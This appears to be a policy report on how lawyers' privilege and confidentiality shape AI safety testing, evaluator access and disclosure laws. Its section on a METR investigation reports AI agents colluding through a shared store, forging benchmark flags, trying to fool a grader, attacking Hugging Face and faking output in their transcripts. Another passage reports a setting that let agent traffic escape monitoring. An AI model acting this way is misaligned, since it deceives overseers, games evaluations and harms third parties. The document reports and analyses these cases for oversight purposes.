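As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have published its rules for how lawyers review safety research or said how often lawyers ask for changes. Outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers mostly correct legal terms, as Google said, or also influence which studies go ahead.

### Wording, publication and the choice of study

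Kuhl's ruling gives the same protection to advice on how to describe research, whether to publish it and what to study next, although the three are very different for someone who wants to know whether a product is safe.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 1,000 conversations with users who mention suicide. The chatbot gives dangerous advice in 8 of the 800 short conversations and 92 of the 200 long ones, for an overall failure rate of 10 per cent.

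A lawyer who advises on wording might replace "dangerous" with "non-compliant". A hurried manager may then take the report less seriously, but it still includes the 10 per cent figure and the contrast between long and short conversations. Edits do serious damage when they remove the numbers, as the states said happened to Mosseri's presentation. Even then, the developer's testers have the results, and the original slides may survive.

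If the lawyer advises against publication, parents and other developers do not learn about the failures. The company's engineers can still read the full report and fix the chatbot, unless the lawyer has also restricted who can see it internally. A plaintiff may later get the report through discovery.

Now suppose the lawyer reads the plan before the test and advises leaving out the long conversations, because bad results would be hard to explain in court. The testers run the 800 short ones and report 8 failures, or 1 per cent. Every number in the report is accurate and nobody has altered a document, but the engineers have no reason to suspect that the chatbot becomes much more dangerous as a conversation goes on. This is the only one of the three kinds of advice that changes what the company tests.

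It is also the hardest to discover afterwards. A plaintiff's lawyer could ask an engineer under oath whether the company had tested long conversations, and she would have to say no. If he then asked whether a lawyer had advised against testing them, the company would claim privilege, and the claim would probably succeed under Kuhl's ruling.

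## What regulators, outside evaluators and the public learn

When lawyers direct a test, the developer may still want to share the results with a government agency or an independent evaluator. American law makes this risky, because showing a privileged document to one outsider usually waives the privilege towards everyone else, including people suing the company. The developer may therefore withhold findings it would otherwise be willing to share.

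### Telling one outsider

*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) is the clearest warning to developers in California that they can lose privilege over documents they give the government, even if the government promises to keep them confidential. A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft of some of his files, and gave them copies. The prosecutors promised not to pass the documents to private parties. DC Comics, which was fighting the heirs over the rights to Superman, then demanded everything the prosecutors had received. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the heirs' side could no longer claim privilege for those documents.

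Selective waiver would let a client give up privilege towards the government but keep it against everyone else. The Eighth Circuit accepted it in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), because it did not want to discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate them. Nearly every other federal appeals court to decide the question has rejected it. These courts reason that privilege exists to help clients talk to their lawyers, whereas a company that hands a report to prosecutors is usually hoping for leniency. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has not ruled it out for companies that first sign a confidentiality agreement with the government agency.

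Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. A company forfeits it by giving the material to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on to one. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. let Dow Chemical keep this protection for tax documents it had shown to its auditor, because the auditor was not an opponent and was expected to keep them confidential. A regulator with the power to sue can count as an opponent, so a company that shows it the material can lose the protection.

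The common-interest doctrine also lets separate parties share privileged material if they are pursuing a joint legal strategy. For example, two developers defending similar copyright suits could agree to exchange their lawyers' memos. The doctrine would not cover a developer and an evaluator whose only shared interest is making models safer, because that goal is not a legal strategy.

### Losing one document or the whole file

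Once a company has disclosed one privileged document, its opponent will ask for the others on the same subject. Losing privilege over those documents too is called subject-matter waiver. Since 2008, Federal Rule of Evidence 502 has limited this waiver for disclosures made in federal proceedings or to federal agencies. The company loses privilege over the undisclosed documents only if it waived privilege intentionally, they concern the same subject as the disclosed document, and it would be unfair to consider the disclosed document without them.

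Rule 502 also preserves privilege when a company discloses documents by accident, provided it took reasonable care and acted promptly to correct the mistake. A federal judge can order that documents produced in a lawsuit remain privileged in every other American court. But the drafting committee considered and left out selective waiver, which would have let a company show a privileged report to a regulator and still withhold it from others. The rule therefore doesn't protect a report that a company chooses to hand over, though it can protect the rest of the file.

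For reasons of fairness, courts also stop a company from citing its good results while withholding the bad ones. For example, the chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1 per cent of short conversations but 46 per cent of long ones. If its developer told a jury only about the short conversations, a judge would very probably order it to produce the results from the long ones.

### A government institute, an evaluator and a system card

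If the developer showed the whole report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, Rule 502 would probably limit the loss of privilege to the report itself. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a US federal agency, so a developer that shared the report with it would have to rely on older and less predictable case law.

Letting either institute test the model for itself would be safer, because nobody hands over a lawyer's communication and so there is no privilege to lose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. Government testers found several ways around them, and the companies used the results to strengthen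 their safeguards. With this kind of testing, though, the institute has to discover the problem with long conversations again.

Whether a company can share privileged material with a contracted evaluator without losing protection depends largely on whom she works for. Lawyers who hire her to help them give legal advice can show her the material under the *Kovel* rule, but she then needs the client's permission to publish. If she is independent and decides for herself what to publish, her findings are more credible, but she is not helping the lawyers, so showing her their memo would probably waive attorney-client privilege even if she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. *Deloitte* might still protect work product, but an evaluator who intends to publish is much less likely than the auditor in that case to keep it confidential.

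Publishing a result in a system card ends privilege for that result, but the rest of the lawyers' file may stay privileged. After Alan Dershowitz wrote a book about defending Claus von Bülow against a charge of attempted murder, the Second Circuit held in 1987 that von Bülow had given up privilege only for the conversations in the book, because he had not used them in court to gain an advantage. On this reasoning, a developer could publish the 1 per cent failure rate and keep the 46 per cent rate privileged, as long as it never relied on the card in a lawsuit. A state could sue over the half-truth, but it would first have to find out about the long conversations.

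Companies are penalized for openness under most of these rules, so Luminos.Law understandably advised clients to disclose little. A company can still write a separate, ordinary report for outsiders under these rules, though plaintiffs could probably get that report too.

### Volkswagen's missing report

Volkswagen's investigation of its emissions scandal produced no final report that outsiders could demand. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen hired the law firm Jones Day, which interviewed hundreds of employees and shared findings with the US Department of Justice.

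Volkswagen promised to publish interim results by the end of April 2016 but then decided not to, saying that publication could harm its position in talks with the American authorities. In 2017 its chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, told shareholders that Jones Day had written no final report and would not write one.

The public instead received a roughly 30-page statement of facts, which Volkswagen accepted in January 2017 as part of its plea agreement with prosecutors. The statement explains how engineers designed the software. It also says that about 40 employees destroyed documents, and that several engineers had taken an in-house lawyer's remarks as a suggestion to do so. This is far more than most companies reveal. But the two sides negotiated the text to support a guilty plea, and readers cannot tell what else Jones Day found.

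Prosecutors in Munich did not accept that summary, and in March 2017 they searched Jones Day's office there and seized files from the investigation. In 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court allowed them to use the files, so a company can't assume that American privilege will protect its documents abroad.

### WilmerHale's review of OpenAI

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The next month, a committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened. A lawyer who advises boards told Bloomberg Law, for *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, that boards like such investigations because privilege protects what they uncover, and that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

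WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. According to the summary, the previous board dismissed Altman because of a "breakdown in trust" between them, not out of concern about product safety or security. The summary also stated that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (also reported in Fortune, 2024).

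The summary does not explain what destroyed the directors' trust. Outsiders could not check the statement about safety without the interviews or documents. OpenAI may have kept the summary short to preserve privilege, but it may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment or protect employees' privacy.

Two years later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, testified in court that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported in May 2026. She also described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. *Upjohn*'s distinction between facts and communications implies that a privileged review could not stop a witness from describing what she had seen, but the public had to wait for a trial to hear it.

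### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI dealt with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face differently, by inviting in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack in detail over more than 70 pages.

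OpenAI had been testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal store and found they could leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

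Within hours they had worked out how to forge the flags. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. More than half of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the grader worked.

The investigators' understanding depended heavily on what OpenAI gave them. By the end of their first visit, they had about 285 transcripts. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

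The investigators learned only after receiving the fuller set that some agents had successfully faked the output of commands in their own transcripts. They found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. A report based on the second visit would not have included this finding.

OpenAI was generous with data but kept considerable control over the investigation. The two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

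METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to be tactful, even if, like METR, it takes no payment from the company.

The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company investigated the attack. According to The Decoder, METR had previously proposed that such investigations also look for root causes, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Readers of its report therefore learn a lot about what the agents were thinking, but little about what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand, which is largely what California's lawsuit is about.

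| | Volkswagen | OpenAI's board | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Jones Day | WilmerHale | METR, with a Redwood researcher |
| Who could limit publication | Volkswagen, until prosecutors demanded a statement | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, through redactions |
| What the public received | An agreed statement of facts | A short summary | A detailed report with excerpts |
| What was missing | The investigators' own conclusions | The reasons for the loss of trust | Management's knowledge and the causes in training |

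These investigations had different subjects, so comparing them can't prove that METR would have published more about Volkswagen or OpenAI's board. A law firm defending a client also owes that client a duty that METR does not, and few clients would pay a firm to publish evidence against them.

### What developers have to disclose

New laws require some disclosure regardless of who ran the tests. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) places its strictest duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

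New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In use; the European Commission has had power to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026 |
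| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What a company may leave out of public documents | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law protects | Broadly similar material | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
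| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | General state employment law | EU whistleblower law, and a promise not to retaliate |

None of these lists includes legal privilege as a reason to redact a public document. It is doubtful that a Californian developer could withhold privileged material as information "another law protects", because a client can always waive its own privilege. California also requires a company to describe what it redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

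The laws do not abolish legal privilege. A developer must summarise the danger it found but need not attach its lawyer's memo about possible lawsuits. The European code is stricter in one respect, because signatories promise to give the EU's AI Office their full model reports, with redactions only for national security. European privilege is also narrower. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court held that privilege in competition investigations does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers, and earlier case law limits it to lawyers qualified in Europe. Nobody appears to have tested these rules in an AI case.

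California's disclosure duty has a bigger gap. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to suicidal users would not normally qualify, however often it does so. Lawyers have the most reason to test for this sort of harm confidentially, because families are already suing over it. The law forces developers to disclose results about dangers such as biological weapons, which lawyers' test plans tend to omit. It does little to make them disclose the results that lawyers are most likely to hold.

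Incident reporting has a similar limit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53 because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the law covers the agents' deception. The European code covers the attack more clearly because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, though most of the transcripts METR studied came from an internal model.

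The public may learn little even from the reports that developers file. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the quarterly summaries from California's public records law, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries of incidents.

An employee could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects a safety tester who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. It is less clear whether the law protects her if she learned of the danger in a privileged test. California's general whistleblower law does not stop employers from enforcing lawyer-client confidentiality, and a court might read SB 53 the same way. She would have a stronger claim to protection if she described how the model behaves than if she handed over the lawyer's report.

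### Secrecy without lawyers

The most important recent redactions at an AI developer were unrelated to legal privilege. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

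METR could still publish its main conclusions, including unwelcome ones. Anthropic had also shown METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned that METR disagreed with Anthropic, but they didn't see most of the evidence that might settle who was right.

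Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Both are reasonable. For example, a description of a working method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to a competitor, and spreading it could make the risk worse. But a company can also use commercial sensitivity as an excuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it does.

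In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on evaluators' judgement in this way. Cotra was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too new to have settled standards for verifying safety claims, so other researchers need to see and debate the evidence. This argument supports publishing methods and results more strongly than publishing training secrets, though the two were apparently hard to separate in Anthropic's case.

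Redactions seem to increase with access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports no important redactions beyond those it notes. In October, Anthropic removed nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it could have vetoed the whole document. That review was based only on the company's internal risk report. The November assessment used much more sensitive information, and the public saw a smaller part of what METR had relied on.

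A company can show an outside evaluator a trade secret under a non-disclosure agreement without losing trade secret protection. If it shows the evaluator a lawyer's memo under the same agreement, it probably loses the privilege over that memo. Commercial secrecy therefore mostly keeps evidence from the public, while privilege also gives the company a reason to keep it from evaluators.

### What evaluators inside the company need

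Developers have started letting evaluators work inside their offices with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee found that changing a single setting made the company's software mislabel traffic from its AI agents, so much of that traffic escaped monitoring. METR thought someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this.

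The paper recommends giving evaluators three sources of evidence that they can check against one another. They need to test the company's systems directly, question employees, and read records such as agent logs, incident reports, evaluation transcripts, board minutes and decisions to release models. For example, evaluators might read in an incident report that a monitor caught a rogue agent, then find in the log that the monitor raised the alarm two hours late.

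In experiments on small models, Goyal and colleagues found that more access does not always help. Auditors looking for unfair treatment of different groups gained more from extra data and computing power than from access to a model's internal workings. But that access was decisive when a developer tried to fool the auditor by substituting the model's answer to a different question.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that sharing records such as board minutes and incident reports may expose them to compelled disclosure, and that lawyers have to spend time checking and redacting them. Their main legal example is the report that Capital One had to hand over. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny may also take on legal risks that a less cooperative competitor avoids.

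The Capital One example is weaker than it looks. The company lost mainly because its report served a business purpose. Most agent logs and transcripts are also ordinary business records, so a plaintiff could demand them whether or not an evaluator had read them. An embedded evaluator adds notes by an expert with no duty to protect the company, and a public report from which plaintiffs' lawyers can learn what to ask for.

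The paper suggests that evaluators should warn the company if someone demands their notes, unless the law forbids it, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. It also considers an exit clause that would let a developer block publication as long as the public was told the assessment took place. More companies might agree to assessments on those terms, but they could then suppress the ones that went badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers already have substantial influence over when outsiders assess them, what the assessment covers and whether it is published. It proposes giving full reports to boards and sometimes regulators, and redacted versions to everyone else.

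Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed narrower limits. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the company could redact privileged material, security details, commercial secrets and other parties' confidential information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This would work well for trade secrets, but redaction may come too late for privileged material, because the company could have lost the privilege when it let the evaluator read the document.

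A cautious lawyer would therefore remove the document before the evaluator arrived. The evaluator could then truthfully write that no redaction had affected her conclusions, because she would not know the document existed. The paper recommends that a developer give its reasons whenever it refuses a request for information, but an evaluator cannot ask about a test she has never heard of. In a lawsuit, she would at least have a privilege log listing the date and general subject of each withheld document.

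## Whether confidentiality encourages testing, and other ways to protect findings

The best argument for lawyer-directed testing is that the company might otherwise not run the test. Suppose a developer suspects that its companion chatbot encourages eating disorders. If it tests the chatbot and confirms this, it has to pay for a repair or risk punitive damages for ignoring a known danger. If it doesn't test, a plaintiff has to prove that it should have known about the danger. A manager who thinks mainly about lawsuits may prefer not to test, or may test without writing anything down. Privilege reduces the legal risk of finding out, and a company that knows about a fault can repair it.

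On this view, need-to-know groups and missing recommendations are weak objections to privilege, because nobody would have run the test without it, and engineers are better off with some of the findings than with none.

### A trade-off with invented numbers

The number of serious faults a company repairs depends on how many tests it runs, how many such faults each test finds and what share of those the engineers hear about in enough detail to fix. In the table, an ordinary programme runs 60 tests a year and the engineers repair 80 per cent of the serious faults it finds. Putting lawyers in charge makes managers less afraid of testing but cuts the share repaired to 50 per cent.

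| | Tests | Serious faults per test | Share repaired | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 60 | 1.0 | 80% | 48 |
| Lawyers in charge, much more testing | 100 | 1.0 | 50% | 50 |
| Lawyers in charge, slightly more testing | 80 | 1.0 | 50% | 40 |
| Lawyers in charge, much more testing but a narrower threat model | 100 | 0.9 | 50% | 45 |
| Protection that lets engineers read everything | 70 | 1.0 | 80% | 56 |

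The lawyers' programme does better than the ordinary one only in the second row. With these shares, the company would have to run 60 per cent more tests under its lawyers to match the ordinary programme. This count treats all faults as equally serious, though. If managers avoid exactly those tests that would reveal the worst dangers, running a few of them could be more useful than running dozens of routine ones.

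The last row shows why some lawyers and economists want a different kind of protection. If engineers could read the findings without putting confidentiality at risk, even a small increase in testing would be a gain.

### What cybersecurity lawyers expect

Companies can rarely keep a security test confidential if they run it before a break-in, so cybersecurity is a reasonable place to check whether fear of disclosure deters testing. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this deterrence was more theoretical than real. One lawyer reasoned that an assessment is unlikely to identify the weakness that intruders later use, and that the improvement in security outweighs the small legal risk.

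Some lawyers disagreed. One said the lack of privilege discouraged testing and made the tests less frank, because a candid description of a client's security would be a "roadmap for plaintiffs".

The first lawyer's reasoning is weaker for AI. A company network has thousands of possible weaknesses, and an assessor may well list fifty without finding the one that matters. But an AI red team studies behaviour that ordinary users will meet. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in ten conversations about suicide, and a million people have such conversations, the red team has very probably found the same failure that will later appear in a lawsuit. AI developers therefore have more reason than most companies to worry about what their own tests find.

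Developers also have more reason to test. Nobody can tell whether a model will behave well by reading its code, so a developer that stopped testing would not know how its product behaves.

### Thirty years of environmental audit laws

Better evidence comes from environmental audits, which are companies' own checks on whether their factories obey environmental law. In the 1980s, companies began to complain that an honest audit created written proof of their violations. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes the theory that followed, which is that companies audit too little because they fear what others will do with the findings.

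In 1993, American states began passing laws to encourage audits. Some made the audit privileged, some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported themselves, and many did both. According to *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022), twenty-seven states have passed such statutes and nineteen have adopted milder policies. A company does not need a lawyer to qualify for these protections. Because some states passed laws and others didn't, researchers could compare them.

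The National Conference of State Legislatures, which advises state lawmakers, published the most direct comparison in 1998. Interviewers asked environmental managers at 988 factories whether they audited and whether they had ever reported a violation found in an audit. Stoner and Miller (1999) report the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws…*.

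| | States with an audit law | States with a milder policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that audit | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Factories that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing factories that had reported a violation | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing became slightly more common everywhere, and the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Among managers who knew that their state had an audit law, 62 per cent said the law had made no difference to their programme and 27 per cent said it had made a minor one.

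Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed these laws and paid for the study, though it did not write the questions. Only 41 per cent of the factories responded, and factories that never audited had less reason to take part. Some companies also feared what an audit could expose them to. In states with audit laws, 47 per cent of the factories that did not audit said a very important reason was that officials might obtain the report and use it against them, so the laws had evidently not reassured those factories.

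They may have been right to worry, because a federal court in Texas refused to apply the state's audit privilege in the Sierra Club's 2021 Clean Air Act case, as Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* explains. The surveys therefore show that an unreliable privilege did little to encourage audits. A reliable one might do more, but the privilege lawyers can offer for routine AI tests is also unreliable.

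Later studies used records of what companies did instead of asking them. *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Diah, 2011) examined facilities owned by S&P 500 companies. It modelled the decision to audit together with compliance, because a well-run company may be more likely to do both. Facilities that audited were more likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, but the state laws had no significant effect on whether they audited. Facilities in states with an audit privilege were less likely to comply.

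The most favourable evidence is from Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*. They tracked toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003. Privilege was associated with emissions about 16 per cent lower in one model and 8 per cent lower in another, while complete immunity from penalties was associated with emissions 12 and 5 per cent higher. Their explanation is that privilege encourages companies to look for problems, but complete immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent them. They reached the same conclusion about privilege in the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013).

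If they are right, confidentiality is a better incentive than forgiveness. But they could not observe the audits, so they inferred this explanation from the emissions. The laws also varied only from state to state, so their 22,408 observations contain much less independent information than a sample of that size normally would. Their finding on privilege is in the opposite direction to Khanna and Diah's. The two studies measured different things, since a company can break the Clean Air Act by filing a form late without emitting more, but neither study explains the other's result.

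Privilege may also affect how often regulators inspect. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, studied about 9,500 sites that handled hazardous waste and found that inspections were less likely in states with an audit privilege and no immunity. Ninety per cent of the factories in the 1998 survey said they audited partly to find violations before inspectors did. If a privilege led officials to inspect less, it could weaken one of the main reasons to audit.

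Hester concludes that nobody has comprehensive data on whether such privileges improve behaviour or obstruct enforcement, and proposes that agencies run experiments to find out. An AI regulator could try this by protecting some developers' findings for two years and counting their tests and repairs. But with so few leading developers, it would be hard to separate the effect of the privilege from the effects of other changes.

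An environmental auditor compares a factory with written rules and usually knows what a violation looks like, whereas a red team may be looking for a failure that nobody has seen before. The audit studies are therefore better evidence about the compliance checks that lawyers favour than about open-ended exploration.

### Lower penalties instead of secrecy

The EPA preferred to reward companies for reporting their own violations. Under a policy it adopted in 1995, a company that found a violation through an audit, reported it promptly and corrected it could avoid most of the fine, though it still had to give up any significant profit from the violation.

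Stafford's model shows how the incentive works. Let p be the chance that a company has broken the rules, s the chance that an inspector catches it, F the normal fine, R the reduced fine and A the cost of an audit. The company does better by auditing and confessing if

A + pR < psF.

Suppose p is 0.3, s is 0.5, F is $1 million, R is $200,000 and A is $40,000. The company expects to lose $150,000 if it keeps quiet and $100,000 if it audits and confesses, so it audits. But if obeying the rules from the start would have cost $120,000, that is less than the expected loss from keeping quiet and more than the expected loss from auditing and confessing, so the discount gives the company a reason to stop obeying them. Lower penalties can therefore make companies more likely to report violations but less careful to avoid them.

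The threat of inspection matters as much as the discount. In 1996, the EPA wrote to 22 Midwestern steel mills, offering reduced penalties and warning that inspectors would visit the following year. Twelve reported violations. Stoner and Miller cite this example to support their agency's policy, and there was no comparison group, but the offer drew out some information without making it secret.

Companies may report mostly minor violations. Stafford describes later work by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that the typical violation reported under the policy was small, such as a missing form. An AI developer offered the same terms might report a late risk assessment more readily than a model that had escaped its test environment. A regulator's discount on penalties also doesn't protect a developer from private lawsuits, which are its main fear when a chatbot has harmed a teenager.

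### What hospitals learn from being sued

Doctors have long argued that fear of malpractice suits stops hospitals from discussing mistakes. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this claim for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). She surveyed more than 400 people who managed risk, legal claims or quality of care in American hospitals, and interviewed 35 people in depth.

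She found that hospitals had become more open about errors even though patients could still sue them. More than 80 per cent of the hospitals had a policy of apologising to patients after an error, and more than 95 per cent used information from lawsuits to try to make care safer. Hospitals sometimes learned from lawsuits about errors that their own staff had not reported, and the medical records, expert opinions and depositions gave a fuller account than an internal form.

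The hospital employees were describing their own work and may have exaggerated how much they learned. Lawsuits are also slow, and most injured patients never sue. Nearly every state already protected some internal reviews of doctors' work, so Schwartz's results do not show how hospitals would behave without any confidentiality. But they are evidence against the claim that people cannot learn from mistakes while lawsuits are possible.

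The lesson applies to AI developers only if someone passes on what lawsuits reveal. Hospital risk managers had the job of reading lawsuits for safety lessons, but GM had no one doing this when an opponent's expert took apart its ignition switches. A developer that leaves its lawsuits entirely to outside lawyers could pay for the same discovery without learning anything from it.

### The case for a duty to write things down

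Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that lawsuits give companies a reason to write less, but they draw the opposite conclusion from supporters of privilege, that governments should require companies to document dangers. Without that legal duty, they argue, developers have a "perverse incentive" to leave dangers out of the record. They quote published legal advice about an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, and whose email later helps someone sue the company.

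If officials wait for strong evidence of a danger before they regulate, and companies control the evidence, a company can delay regulation by not collecting any. Casper and colleagues therefore propose 15 rules meant to produce information, most of which require documentation of things such as risk assessments, security and shutdown procedures. They would also let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, so that unusually sparse documentation would count against the defendant. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed allowed this.

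The argument for a duty is strong where officials can specify what the document must contain. A law can require a developer to record the failure rate on a named test, but it is harder to require engineers to investigate problems the law doesn't name. An engineer can complete every section of a required risk assessment without mentioning odd behaviour she noticed, and a lawyer can help her word it. Casper and colleagues also rely on legal advice and past lawsuits, and do not measure how often developers suppress a warning.

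California and Europe now impose some of these duties, but mostly for catastrophic risks, so developers still largely decide what to write down about everyday harms.

### Protections that do not depend on a lawyer

Other industries protect some safety information because of what it is for, whoever wrote it. The main American examples protect very different things.

| Protection | What it protects | Who may see it | What litigants can still get |
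|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation | Hospital staff, the organisation and a few others | Medical records, testimony and documents kept for other purposes |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | The identity of people who report mistakes | NASA's analysts see the full report, and anyone can read an anonymous version | Flight data, maintenance records and testimony |
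| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Privilege over technical warnings shared through a federal channel | Federal agencies and other organisations in the scheme | The company's own records of an attack |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Required reports, and documents written solely to prepare them | Federal officials | Anything written for another purpose |
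| Federal Rule of Evidence 407 | Repairs made after an injury | Anyone, since the rule only limits what a jury hears | Details of the repair, and its use as evidence on other points |

The 2005 law is the closest to what an AI developer would want. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and it recommended legal protection for reports of errors. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the hospital can now write a frank analysis and send it to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed outside body that compares the case with others and sends back advice. The patient's lawyer can get the medical chart and question the nurse, but can't get the analysis. Hospital staff can use the analysis to change how they store or label the drug.

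In 2019, the health department's inspector general reported that 59 per cent of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with one of these organisations. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80 per cent said its feedback had helped prevent further harm. But these are the hospitals' opinions, and nobody has established how many injuries the law prevented.

Courts have also had to decide what a hospital may put in the protected system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold reports of harmful incidents from a patient's family by placing the reports there, because state law required the hospital to keep them anyway. An AI version would need the same limit, or developers could withhold ordinary test logs by moving them into it.

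### Reports from the cockpit

The aviation system began after a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

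Pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to collect reports of their mistakes because it could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its analysts remove names from each report, return the identifying part to the sender and publish an anonymous version. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

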